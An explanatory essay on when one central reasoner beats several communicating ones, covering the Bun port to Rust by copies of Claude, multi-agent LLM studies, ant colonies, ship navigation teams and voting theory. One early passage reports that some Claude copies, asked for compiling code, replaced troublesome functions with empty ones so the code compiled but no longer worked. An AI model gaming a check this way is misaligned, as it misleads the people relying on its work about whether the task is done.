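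Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in making this sound impressive. He says that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June, and some outside evidence supports him. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was later than any official release at the time.

Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then tested the process on three of the 1,448 files. One copy of Claude translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw the changes but not the translator's reasoning. This narrow view was an advantage, because they couldn't be persuaded by reasoning they hadn't read. Sumner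 also told them to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that the new code would release the same memory twice.

De Prony's project had a ready-made procedure, tiny interfaces, workers who didn't need to know the purpose of their work, and easy ways to check it. The Bun port had the procedure, because the old program defined what every part of the new one should do, and it also had excellent checks. Bun's tests make about a million comparisons, and its developers had written them in a third language, so the same tests worked on both versions. Within two days of the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23, and a few days later every test passed on all six types of machine. Ought's judges had no comparable way to find out when they were wrong.

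The interfaces between the pieces were less tidy. About two minutes after Sumner set the copies to work on all the files, they began to interfere with one another's unsaved changes, and he had to ban the commands responsible. The old program was also a single unit whose parts referred to one another in circles. Sumner wanted to divide the new one into about 100 units, and removing the circular references revealed about 16,000 errors. It took several more workflows to make the separately translated files fit together.

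The workers also needed to know what their work was for. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, meaning the computer would accept it as valid Rust, some copies replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones. The code then compiled but no longer did its job. A person adding numbers, by contrast, can follow instructions to the letter and still get the right sum. Sumner solved the problem by instructing reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He spent most of the eleven days reading what the workflows produced and changing the workflows when something went wrong.

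He was unusually well placed to do so because he had written the first version of Bun by himself. He and his colleagues had also spent five years dividing it into files, and the port kept most of those divisions. The copies of Claude helped to plan the translation, but they didn't have to work out what the program's parts should be. An experiment closer to Wentworth's objection would give the same workflows the tests without the old code, and see whether they could design and build Bun from scratch.

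## When does one central reasoner do better than several that must communicate?

Sumner had as many as 64 copies of Claude working on Bun at once, but they all followed one guide, and he alone changed the process when something went wrong. His project was distributed in some respects and centralised in others. Many systems are like this, because information, decisions, goals and physical location can each be in one place or in many:

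| System | Information | Decisions | Goals | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A taxi firm with a dispatcher | Central | Central | Mostly shared | Spread out |
| A fish market in a town square | Spread out | Spread out | Different | Central |
| Phones that train a shared program | Spread out | Central | Shared | Spread out |

*Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026) distinguishes distribution, which concerns where the parts are, from decentralisation, which concerns how they depend on one another. In one example, each phone trains a copy of a program on its own user's data, then sends the changes, but not the data, to a server that combines them. Computer scientists call this federated learning and often describe it as decentralised because the data stay on the phones, but every phone depends on the server. Conversely, the computers that run a cryptocurrency may have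 no central authority and still sit in the same data centre.

Arguments about whether one central reasoner does better mostly concern who holds the information and who makes the decisions. In a centralised design, a single decision-maker receives the relevant information, while in a distributed design several units hold different information, decide locally and exchange limited messages.

### What a summary leaves out

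Suppose one of four people stole a painting, and each is equally likely to have done it. The case file identifies the thief. An assistant reads the file and tells the detective only that the thief is left-handed, which is true of two of the four. The detective can only guess between those two.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put this in general terms. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context (here, the file) and M the messages that someone writes after reading it. Then

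I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Picking out one of four equally likely people takes two bits of information. The file supplies both bits and the assistant's message supplies one.

Anyone who has the file could write the same message and then guess exactly as its reader would, so the best use of the file can't lead to more mistakes than the best use of the message. This is true for any number of assistants, as long as everything they know comes from the file.

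The argument assumes what Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization", meaning that the single reasoner uses all the information in its context. If a detective misses an important line in a 4,000-page file, a message repeating that line would help her even though it adds no new information. The inequality limits what an ideal reasoner could do, and real ones may fall far short of that limit.

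Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves that if all the members of a group start with the same evidence, exchanging messages cannot add information about the answer. He points out that discussion may still help, because it is one way to think more about the evidence.

Even then, members may not know what to pass on. Suppose three clerks each toss a coin, and they need to know whether the number of heads is odd. They can't learn anything about the answer from one or two of the tosses, so they need all three. If a manager asked each clerk to report only what seemed relevant, none would have a reason to report anything. The man who read about the lorry ban while checking the bridge for rust was in a similar position.

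### Two sluice-keepers

Planning also gets much harder when the people who act see different things. Two keepers might each control a gate on the same river. Each sees only his own water gauge, which has ten possible readings, and opens or shuts his gate. Whether the town floods depends on both readings and both gates.

An office that could see both gauges would compare the four ways of setting the gates for each of the 100 combinations of readings, so it could make the whole plan by checking 400 cases. The keepers, however, have to agree on rules in advance. When the upper gauge reads 7, the upper keeper must do the same thing whatever the lower gauge shows, and the best choice depends on the lower keeper's entire rule, so they can't work out their rules one reading at a time. Each keeper has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible rules, which makes about a million pairs to compare.

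A keeper's choice on the second day may also depend on what he saw on the first. A two-day rule has to cover 110 situations, so each keeper has about 10³³ possible rules. If the two gauges show everything that matters about the river's present state, the office can ignore yesterday's readings and plan backwards from the last day.

Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that no method removes this difficulty in general. For a single controller who sees everything, the time needed to find the best plan grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its cube. For two controllers who see different things, no fixed power is enough in the worst cases. The proof applies only to finding the best possible plan, so the keepers might still prevent most floods with a simple rule. They could also telephone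 each other, and if calls were free and instant, they could act as one controller.

### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought the centre usually can't get the information it needs. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much of what an economy needs to know exists only in scattered pieces, such as which machine is idle and which ship is about to sail half empty. Much of this never gets into statistics, and some of it is out of date by the time a planner could read it. In his example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without having to know what caused the shortage.

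This doesn't contradict Tran and Kiela's inequality, which compares a summary with a context that somebody has already gathered. Hayek's objection is that nobody can gather it. A price conveys very little information, and it works because a manufacturer needs to know only how scarce tin has become, but the council could not have learned about the lorry ban from a price.

Cheap sensors have weakened Hayek's argument in some businesses, since a delivery firm can now follow all its vans on one screen. But a manager still needs time to read the information she receives. At a minute per report, she can read 480 in an eight-hour day, and would need more than ten days to read one from each of 5,000 branches. If she hires people to summarise the reports, she sees only their summaries, so a big organisation with a head office can still make decisions without the full context.

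Distance causes delays that more attention can't remove. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a machine needs an answer within a hundredth of a second, its controller can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, even if the controller takes no time to think. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover about to drive over a cliff can't wait for instructions from Earth. The human body has the same problem on a smaller scale, and the spinal cord can pull a hand away from a hot pan without needing a signal from the brain.

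Distribution can also protect against failures, but only if the units can replace one another. Suppose a computer breaks down on 1 per cent of days. If three computers can each do the whole job and they fail independently, all three will be down on one day in a million. But if ten computers each hold an essential piece of the job, at least one will be down on nearly 10 per cent of days. Units that send false messages cause more trouble than units that stop. Szeląg and colleagues cite the classic result that, in the standard setting, agreement can't be guaranteed once a third of the units send false messages. The smallest group that can tolerate one such unit therefore has four members.

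### Thirteen people and seventy-eight conversations

Adding workers helps less and less even if nobody makes mistakes. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that some of a job usually has to be done in order. If a share p of the work can be divided among n workers and the rest can't, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If nine-tenths of a job can be divided among workers, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast. Adding more workers can never make it ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth can't be divided.

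Amdahl's law leaves out the time workers spend talking to each other. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people have 45 possible channels of communication and a hundred have 4,950. Suppose a job would take one person 100 hours, 90 of which can be divided, and that every pair of workers needs half an hour of conversation. If different pairs can talk at the same time, the job takes

10 + 90/n + 0.5(n − 1) hours

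Thirteen people would finish in about 23 hours, the shortest time possible, while fifty would need 36. This calculation is much like Becker and Murphy's model of coordination costs, with the cost calculated from the number of conversations. If everyone talks only to a coordinator, the thirteen people need 12 conversations instead of 78, but the coordinator has to take part in all 12.

### When to start a fresh agent

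Language models let us measure some of these disadvantages. Here an agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps. An agent working alone keeps everything it has read and written in its context, which keeps growing. If several agents work on the task in turn, each starts with a short context, but its only record of the earlier work is a note from the previous agent.

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model the choice between one agent and several. They assume that an agent makes more mistakes as its context gets longer, that each handoff between agents also causes some mistakes, and that any mistake ruins the task. They define the loss of a step that succeeds with probability q as −ln q. Probabilities multiply along a chain of steps, so losses add, and a task with total loss G succeeds with probability e^(−G).

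Their example is an agent that updates a ledger, one transaction per step. They measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a handoff note takes up 300. The loss on a step with c tokens of context is 0.002 + 0.000005c, and each handoff adds 0.02 to the loss. They chose these numbers to be plausible and did not measure them.

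A single agent has 1,000 + 400t tokens of context at transaction t, so its loss on that transaction is 0.007 + 0.002t. Over L transactions this adds up to

0.008L + 0.001L²

Now suppose that a fresh agent handles each transaction. The first has 1,400 tokens of context and a loss of 0.009. Each later agent also has a note, which makes 1,700 tokens and a loss of 0.0105, and the handoff brings this to 0.0305. The total is

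0.009 + 0.0305(L − 1)

| Transactions | One agent: total loss | One agent: chance of success | Fresh agents: total loss | Fresh agents: chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.180 | 84% | 0.284 | 75% |
| 21 | 0.609 | 54.4% | 0.619 | 53.8% |
| 22 | 0.660 | 51.7% | 0.650 | 52.2% |
| 50 | 2.900 | 5.5% | 1.504 | 22% |
| 100 | 10.800 | 0.002% | 3.029 | 4.8% |

From the twelfth transaction onwards, the single agent is more likely to make a mistake at each step than a fresh agent with a note. But it is more reliable on the earlier transactions, so the fresh agents don't overtake it overall until the twenty-second.

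Using a new agent for every transaction adds unnecessary handoffs. In a long task, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/r), where h is the loss from a handoff and r is the increase in loss from one step to the next. Here that is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5. If each agent handles five transactions, the chance of completing a hundred without a mistake rises from 4.8 to 16 per cent. For a million steps, handoffs must lose almost nothing, as when Meyerson and colleagues passed on the exact position of every disk.

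If longer contexts caused no additional mistakes, one agent would always do at least as well as several, as Tran and Kiela conclude. In the model, a single agent that writes itself a note and clears its context is equivalent to a team, because the result depends on how often the reasoner starts again from a summary, regardless of whether it or a colleague wrote the summary.

### Three hundred ledgers

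Anchan and Sen tested their model with gpt-oss-20b, a small language model from OpenAI. Each ledger started with a balance of 50,000, and the agent had to report the exact balance after every transaction. Some transactions cancelled an earlier one and gave only its reference number, so the agent had to find the amount earlier in its context or in a note. In the divided version, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note for the next.

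They measured how often a single agent made mistakes at each length of context. The rate rose from 2.7 per cent below 2,000 tokens to 71 per cent above 36,000. In a separate set of runs they measured how much a handoff added. From these figures they calculated that dividing the work should pay from the tenth transaction, and predicted how often each design would get through a ledger without a mistake (leaving out percentage fees, which usually come out wrong once the balance is wrong). They tried 100 ledgers of each length:

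| Transactions | One agent: predicted | One agent: observed | Five transactions each: predicted | Five transactions each: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

These are good predictions, but the test was narrow, with one task and one model. All three lengths were beyond the predicted crossover, so the experiment did not test whether a single agent wins on short ledgers. The researchers settled the details of their analysis after the runs finished. Their estimate of the loss from handoffs was so uncertain that the true loss might have been zero. On the shortest ledgers, the divided version wrote about twice as much text as the single agent, because of the notes.

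An earlier trial with the same model shows that the effect of context depends on what counts as a mistake. The researchers put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose in front of arithmetic problems. The model got about 6 per cent of the problems wrong with the longest context, much the same as with none. But as the context grew, it failed more often to follow an instruction to put the answer on a separate line, and with the longest context it left out that line a quarter of the time. A program looking for the line would have rejected all of those replies, even though a person reading the answers would have noticed little difference.

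### The same teams on different kinds of work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with teams on six kinds of work. The expanded version covers 260 combinations of model, task and design, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. There were four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results without checking them. A centralised team had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work, a decentralised team discussed the problem among themselves, and a hybrid team had both a coordinator and some discussion. A single agent got extra steps so that its overall limit matched a team's.

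The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score, so the gain of 80.8 per cent in financial analysis means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

| Work | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
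| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

On the sixth kind of work, tasks done at the command line, independent teams gained 1.7 per cent and centralised teams lost 19.2 per cent. Across all six kinds, the average effect of using a team was −0.3 per cent.

Financial analysis divides easily because one agent can read a company's filings while another reads the news about it. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the job of checking supplies that everyone could already see, and a third the crafting, which was the only necessary job of the three.

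Independent teams also gained 57 per cent in financial analysis, so most of the study's largest gain didn't require the agents to communicate. It came from several agents looking in different places at the same time, much as Maskelyne's calculators worked in parallel on the *Nautical Almanac*.

The teams put much of their effort into communicating. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The average budget was 4,800 tokens, which allows about 670 per turn for the single agent and 110 for the hybrid team. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, as it would if many pairs of agents had to talk. Kim and colleagues extend their fitted curve to predict about 157 turns for a team of ten, which would leave only about 30 tokens per turn.

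They also report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by 4.4, and conclude that a central check catches mistakes before they spread. These figures are estimates, from records of the agents' work, of how much extra work the failures caused, not how often the teams failed. Independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53 per cent, or about 1.2 times as often. Error amplification also had no significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination.

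The researchers then tried to predict how well any combination would do. Their formula explains about 37 per cent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.373) on combinations held back from the fitting. A much simpler formula, which uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches an R² of 0.360, so detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated added very little. The full formula did better at choosing between designs, and picked the best one for 87 per cent of the held-out combinations. But the researchers had fitted it to other results from the same kinds of work, and it predicted scores much less reliably on an entirely new kind.

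Kim and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. The rule held for 15 of 16 pairings of a model with software or command-line work. The formula itself provides weaker evidence, because the term that represents the rule was no longer significant in the strictest statistical check. The term that remained significant shows mainly that tasks which are easy for one agent are also easy for teams.

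### The same amount of thinking

A team can look better than a single agent simply because it thinks more. Tran and Kiela controlled for this by limiting how many tokens each design could spend on reasoning. They used four models and questions that require several linked facts, such as the birthplace of the director of a particular film. In the sequential team, a planner divided the question into steps, and each agent did one step and passed on its result. In the debate, two agents answered separately and criticised each other. These are average scores:

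| Limit on reasoning (tokens) | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams outperformed the single reasoner only at the lowest token limit, which Tran and Kiela discount because it leaves almost no room for reasoning. Debate nearly matched the single reasoner at the highest limit. The models often used fewer tokens than they were allowed, and the count of reasoning tokens was only approximate for two of the four models.

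With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the harder set of questions, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong, while the reverse happened on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent. This sometimes led the team to an answer the single agent missed, but the team also drifted away from the question. In 23 cases, the team wrote down the right answer while reasoning and then gave a different one.

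Tran and Kiela also deliberately corrupted the context, using another model and a limit of 1,000 tokens. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70 per cent. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent led throughout. These results fit Anchan and Sen's account, in which the benefits of a team outweigh the drawbacks of its handoffs only if a single reasoner uses its context poorly. They expect that as models get better at using long contexts, one agent will be the better choice for longer and longer tasks.

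Anchan and Sen also describe a case from Jwalapuram and colleagues in which dividing the work helped. The task involved investors' transactions within long tables of prices. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57.0 per cent when it answered several times and took the most common answer, and 96.5 per cent when an expert divided the work so that separate agents extracted and calculated the figures for each investor. Automatic methods of dividing the same task gained at most 6.6 points. The expert had done the hard part by working out how to divide the task, as de Prony's mathematicians did. The expert's design also included tools that the single model didn't have, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the division.

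### Voting without talking

Debate between copies of a model can usefully be compared with a vote among several of the model's answers, because voting uses extra computation without any communication. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies with this comparison in mind. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, five copies that debated scored 71.5 per cent, which was higher than the 67.0 per cent a single model scored but lower than the 74.7 per cent from a vote among five copies that never communicated.

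Across the studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than single models that could vote or had a matched budget. The gap was only 1.2 points where the budgets were matched. The audit isn't a systematic review, and six of its nine studies were sceptical audits of teams. It also includes results from Tran and Kiela and from Kim and colleagues, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation of their findings.

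In nearly all of these comparisons, every agent could see the same evidence, so messages couldn't add information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment in which messages could add information. Five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1, had to choose the best of four candidates. Every copy saw the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate. Six more criteria favoured the right candidate, but each copy saw only two of those six.

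| What the copies could do | Correct |
|---|---|
| Vote without communicating | 7.7% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Debate, but with messages from unrelated problems | 24.8% |
| One copy answers alone with all the evidence | 92.5% |

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The copies did better by debating than by voting, but they did at least as well when the messages they received were about something else. Most of them started by choosing the wrong candidate. When the other four agreed, a copy changed its mind only 4 per cent of the time in a real debate, compared with 63 per cent when the messages were irrelevant. In 94 per cent of problems, at least one copy left out one or both of the extra criteria it had been given.

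The single copy with all the evidence also used about a thirtieth as many tokens as the debate. The next larger model in this experiment did worse at sharing its evidence. It solved all fifty of its problems with the full evidence and none when the evidence was split, and 94 per cent of what it wrote was private reasoning that the other copies couldn't read.

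## Can a group or a colony be intelligent in ways its members are not?

The five copies of Llama 3.1 had all the evidence they needed between them, but they seldom combined it. Some groups of people and animals pool scattered information every day, and researchers have watched a few of them closely enough to see how.

### Finding a ship's position

In November 1980 the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins spent most of a day on the bridge of a US Navy ship. The research that followed led to *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995), which treats a ship's navigation team as a thinking system. An observer on the bridge can hear nearly all the communication between the parts of this system, which isn't possible with the parts of a brain.

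Near land, the team works out the ship's position every few minutes:

1. The plotter, who stands at the chart, picks three landmarks, such as a lighthouse, a water tower and a chimney.
2. A bearing-taker out on the side of the ship points a telescopic sight at the lighthouse and reads its direction off a scale as three digits. Due east is 090.
3. He reports the digits by telephone, and a recorder writes them in a log.
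4. The plotter sets a protractor to that angle and draws a line through the lighthouse on the chart. If the lighthouse is due east of the ship, the ship must be somewhere on a line running due west from it.
5. The plotter does the same for the other two landmarks. The ship is where the lines cross.

The team as a whole carries out the computation that turns a view of the coast into a point on a map, but no member carries out all of it. The bearing-taker sees the lighthouse but doesn't need to know its position on the chart, which the plotter knows without needing to look at the lighthouse.

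When a group does a task together, one of its members might still be able to do it alone. Seifert and Hutchins write in *Learning from Error* that one person usually navigates alone in the open sea, and a team takes over near port because there may be too much work for any individual. The team mostly gains speed.

Seifert and Hutchins found that the ship navigation teams they studied made errors surprisingly often but corrected virtually all of them before they could affect the result. One reason is that the teams plot three bearing lines. Two are enough to fix a position, and the third should pass very close to where they cross, leaving only a small triangle. If a landmark is three miles away and its bearing is wrong by ten degrees, its line will miss the ship by about half a mile (3 × sin 10°), and the plotter will see a big triangle.

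Another reason is that the jobs overlap. Novices start by taking bearings and move up to plotting, so the person who receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong. Ignorance seemed to make de Prony's adders more accurate, but on the ships a narrow view caused errors. Bearing-takers often treated a bearing as a string of digits and reported directions they would have known were impossible had they thought about where the landmark was. Seifert and Hutchins suggested giving them a display of the full circle of directions as a reminder.

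### House-hunting ants

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in small colonies, often of around a hundred workers. When something destroys their nest, they have to choose another, and they prefer dark ones. Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, gave whole colonies and isolated ants a choice between a dark nest and one whose brightness the researchers could adjust. Colonies picked the darker nest more often than single ants did when the two were almost equally dark, but less often when one was much brighter. On the easiest choices, single ants were right 90 per cent of the time and colonies 80 per cent, according to Yong (2013), in *Madness of Crowds*.

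Both results come from the way a colony decides. A scout that likes a nest goes home and slowly leads one other ant to it. The follower inspects the nest herself, and if she likes it too, she fetches another ant. Better nests gain support faster. Once enough ants have gathered in one nest, they stop leading their nestmates and start carrying them there, which is much quicker.

In an invented example, five ants support each of two nests, and the colony moves once 30 ants support one of them. Support for the slightly darker nest grows by 20 per cent a round and support for the other by 10 per cent. After ten rounds, the darker nest has 31 supporters and the other has 13. The colony makes a clear choice between nests that its ants can barely tell apart, and one ant's bad judgment makes little difference.

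The same process can go wrong when the choice should be easy. The second nest might be so bright that its support grows by only 5 per cent a round. But if 20 scouts happen to find it early while two find the dark one, the bright nest will reach 30 supporters after nine rounds, when the dark nest has about ten. Sasaki told Yong that in such cases the ants at the bad site have no information about the better one. A lone ant visits both, so it is unlikely to miss a large difference.

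An ant colony can compare two nests even when no ant has visited both. Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014) tested this in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*. They glued radio tags to the ants of six colonies and fitted the nests with automatic doors, which kept any ant that had entered one nest out of the other until the colony had decided. Colonies took a median of 38 minutes to decide, the same as when ants could enter both nests, and chose no less accurately. Ants that had seen only the poor nest kept searching for longer, as they would if each ant judged only whether a nest was good enough.

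The experiment was small, and the doors often made little difference. In the three colonies whose new nests were far apart, only 5 of 44 active ants visited both nests even when they were free to. But this also means colonies normally choose a nest when very few of their ants have seen both and can compare them.

Decision times are further evidence that colonies and lone ants choose differently. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, found that a lone ant took longer to settle when she had two nests to choose from than when she had one, presumably because she was comparing them. Colonies took less time with two, as one would expect if the nests were in a race. If two runners each independently take either 60 or 120 minutes with equal probability, each averages 90 minutes, but the first to finish averages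 75.

Dividing the inspections also lets a colony handle more options than a single ant can. In *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2012) gave lone ants and whole colonies a choice of either two nests, one good and one poor, or eight nests, four of each kind. Lone ants chose much worse among eight nests than between two, while colonies chose equally well in both cases. But colonies also fail at some tasks that single ants find easy.

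### Arms that can reach without a brain

Ants in a colony have separate bodies and can survive for a while alone. An octopus is one animal, but its nervous system is unusually spread out. The common octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms.

Germán Sumbre and colleagues reported in 2001 that an octopus arm could still make a reaching movement after they cut its connection with the brain. When they touched the arm or stimulated it electrically, a bend travelled along it towards the tip, almost exactly as in a normal reach. The instructions for this movement must therefore be in the arm. The brain may only have to start the reach and aim it, rather than control every part of a limb that can bend at any point and in any direction.

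The brain also seems not to receive, or not to use, everything the arms detect. In the mid-twentieth century, the zoologist Martin Wells found that octopuses could learn by touch to tell rough objects from smooth ones but not heavy ones from light ones, even though an arm has to pull harder to lift a heavy object. He doubted that an octopus could keep track of where a particular arm was.

In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues gave octopuses a transparent maze to reach into with one arm. Food was in one of three compartments, and a visual marker showed which. The arm had to leave the water on the way, so it couldn't find the food by taste. Nearly all the octopuses eventually learned to guide the arm by sight. The brain can therefore direct a single arm to a place identified only by the eyes, even though arms can carry out much of a movement by themselves. An octopus is more centralised than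 an ant colony, in which no ant receives information from all the others, but its arms control more of their own movement than human arms do.

### Eleven voters

Groups can also gain from having many members who hardly communicate. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet considered a vote between two answers, one of which is correct. If each of n voters is right with probability p, their errors are independent, and n is odd, then

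P(the majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k voters out of n. With eleven voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right if six or more of them are. The chances of exactly six, seven, eight, nine, ten and eleven correct votes are about 22, 24, 18, 9, 3 and 0.4 per cent, which makes about 75 per cent before rounding. A hundred and one such voters would be right 98 per cent of the time. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the effect reverses, and eleven of them get the answer right only 25 per cent of the time.

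The gain depends on the voters' errors being independent. If all the voters copy their answer from the same newspaper, and the newspaper is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is also right 60 per cent of the time, whether there are eleven voters or a hundred and one.

Errors can also be linked when nobody copies anybody. If the public evidence is helpful on three-quarters of questions, where each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, and misleading on the rest, where each is right only 30 per cent of the time, then each voter is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. But a majority vote of eleven is right 71 per cent of the time, rather than the 75 per cent it would reach if their errors were independent. Even a million voters can't exceed 75 per cent, because a large majority is almost always wrong on the misleading questions. Something like this happened to the copies of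 Llama 3.1 when they voted without communicating, since they shared the same misleading evidence.

Ants do not choose independently either, since a scout leads followers to the nest she prefers. But each follower inspects the nest herself before recruiting others to it. Without that inspection, a colony's choice would depend much more on which nest the first scouts happened to find.

### Three judges and a contract

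Voting becomes harder when the answers to several questions have to fit together. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. By law, he owes damages only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he do what a contract would forbid? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
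| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A court of three judges can reach inconsistent conclusions even when each judge is consistent. On separate votes of two to one, it might find that there was a contract, that the builder broke its terms, and that he owes nothing. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are connected in this way, no voting method can do all of the following: accept any views the members may have, provided each member is consistent; treat all members equally; settle every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question; and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. A court that wants to be consistent has to give up at least one of these, for example by voting only on the first two questions and deducing the third answer.

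A court that votes on each condition separately can reach a conclusion that none of its judges holds. If a builder were liable only when three conditions were all met, and each of three judges thought a different one had failed, every condition would pass by two votes to one. The court would then order the builder to pay, although each judge, deciding alone, would have ruled in his favour.

Deducing the verdict from the majority's answers to the two questions can be more accurate than voting on it directly, even when the resulting ruling sounds absurd. Assume that the builder is liable, and that each judge is independently right about each question 70 per cent of the time. A judge deciding alone gets both right, and so rules against him, 49 per cent of the time. A majority of three such judges rules against him 48.5 per cent of the time. If they vote on the two questions separately, each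 majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time, and the court finds him liable 61 per cent of the time. Voting by question also makes the court more likely to find him liable when he isn't. If only one of the two conditions is met, this happens 17 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent when the judges vote on the verdict.

Ought's film-review experiment used a strict version of voting by question, which guaranteed that the final answer followed from the steps. But something must impose such a rule, because the judges of the separate steps can't see whether their answers fit together.

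### A general factor for groups

Some people do well on most mental tests, and some groups may likewise do well on most group tasks. Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested 699 people in two studies, one with 40 groups of three and the other with 152 groups of two to five. The groups did tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip. In the first study, scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores in one study and 44 per cent in the other, much as in tests of individuals. The researchers called this factor "c", for collective intelligence.

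Those percentages are less impressive than they sound. With five tasks, the first factor in this sort of analysis would account for at least 20 per cent of the variance even if the tasks were unrelated. If every pair of tasks correlates at 0.28, the first factor's share is (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or 42 per cent. When the researchers used a method that counts only the variance the tasks share, the figures fell to 31 and 35 per cent.

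A group's c correlated only weakly with its members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of its cleverest member (0.19). Groups tended to do better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26) and when a few people did not dominate the conversation. In the groups that wore devices to record who was speaking, unequal turn-taking had a correlation of −0.41 with c. Groups with a higher proportion of women also tended to do better (0.23), which the researchers attributed mostly to women's higher scores on the emotion-reading test.

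In *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017), Credé and Howardson re-examined data from six samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also thought that groups that seemed not to have tried might have inflated the correlations, since such groups would do badly on every task. The nested data might have inflated them too, because treating all the groups as unrelated cases could mislead. In a World Economic Forum article, *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé argues that performance depends on many things, such as leadership and communication, and not on one general factor.

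Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, explained c more simply, as a result of the members' own IQs. That contradicts the correlation of 0.15. If they are right, c is a property of the group only in the way that average height is.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, and reported that how a group worked together was about twice as important for predicting that factor as its members' individual skill. The sample was much larger than the original paper's, but the team included Woolley and another of that paper's authors. In the studies completed by late 2019, every attempt to reproduce c without Woolley's group failed at least partly, while every attempt that involved her group succeeded. In those studies, c had an average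 correlation of 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40) with performance on a separate, later task, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the differences between groups on that task.

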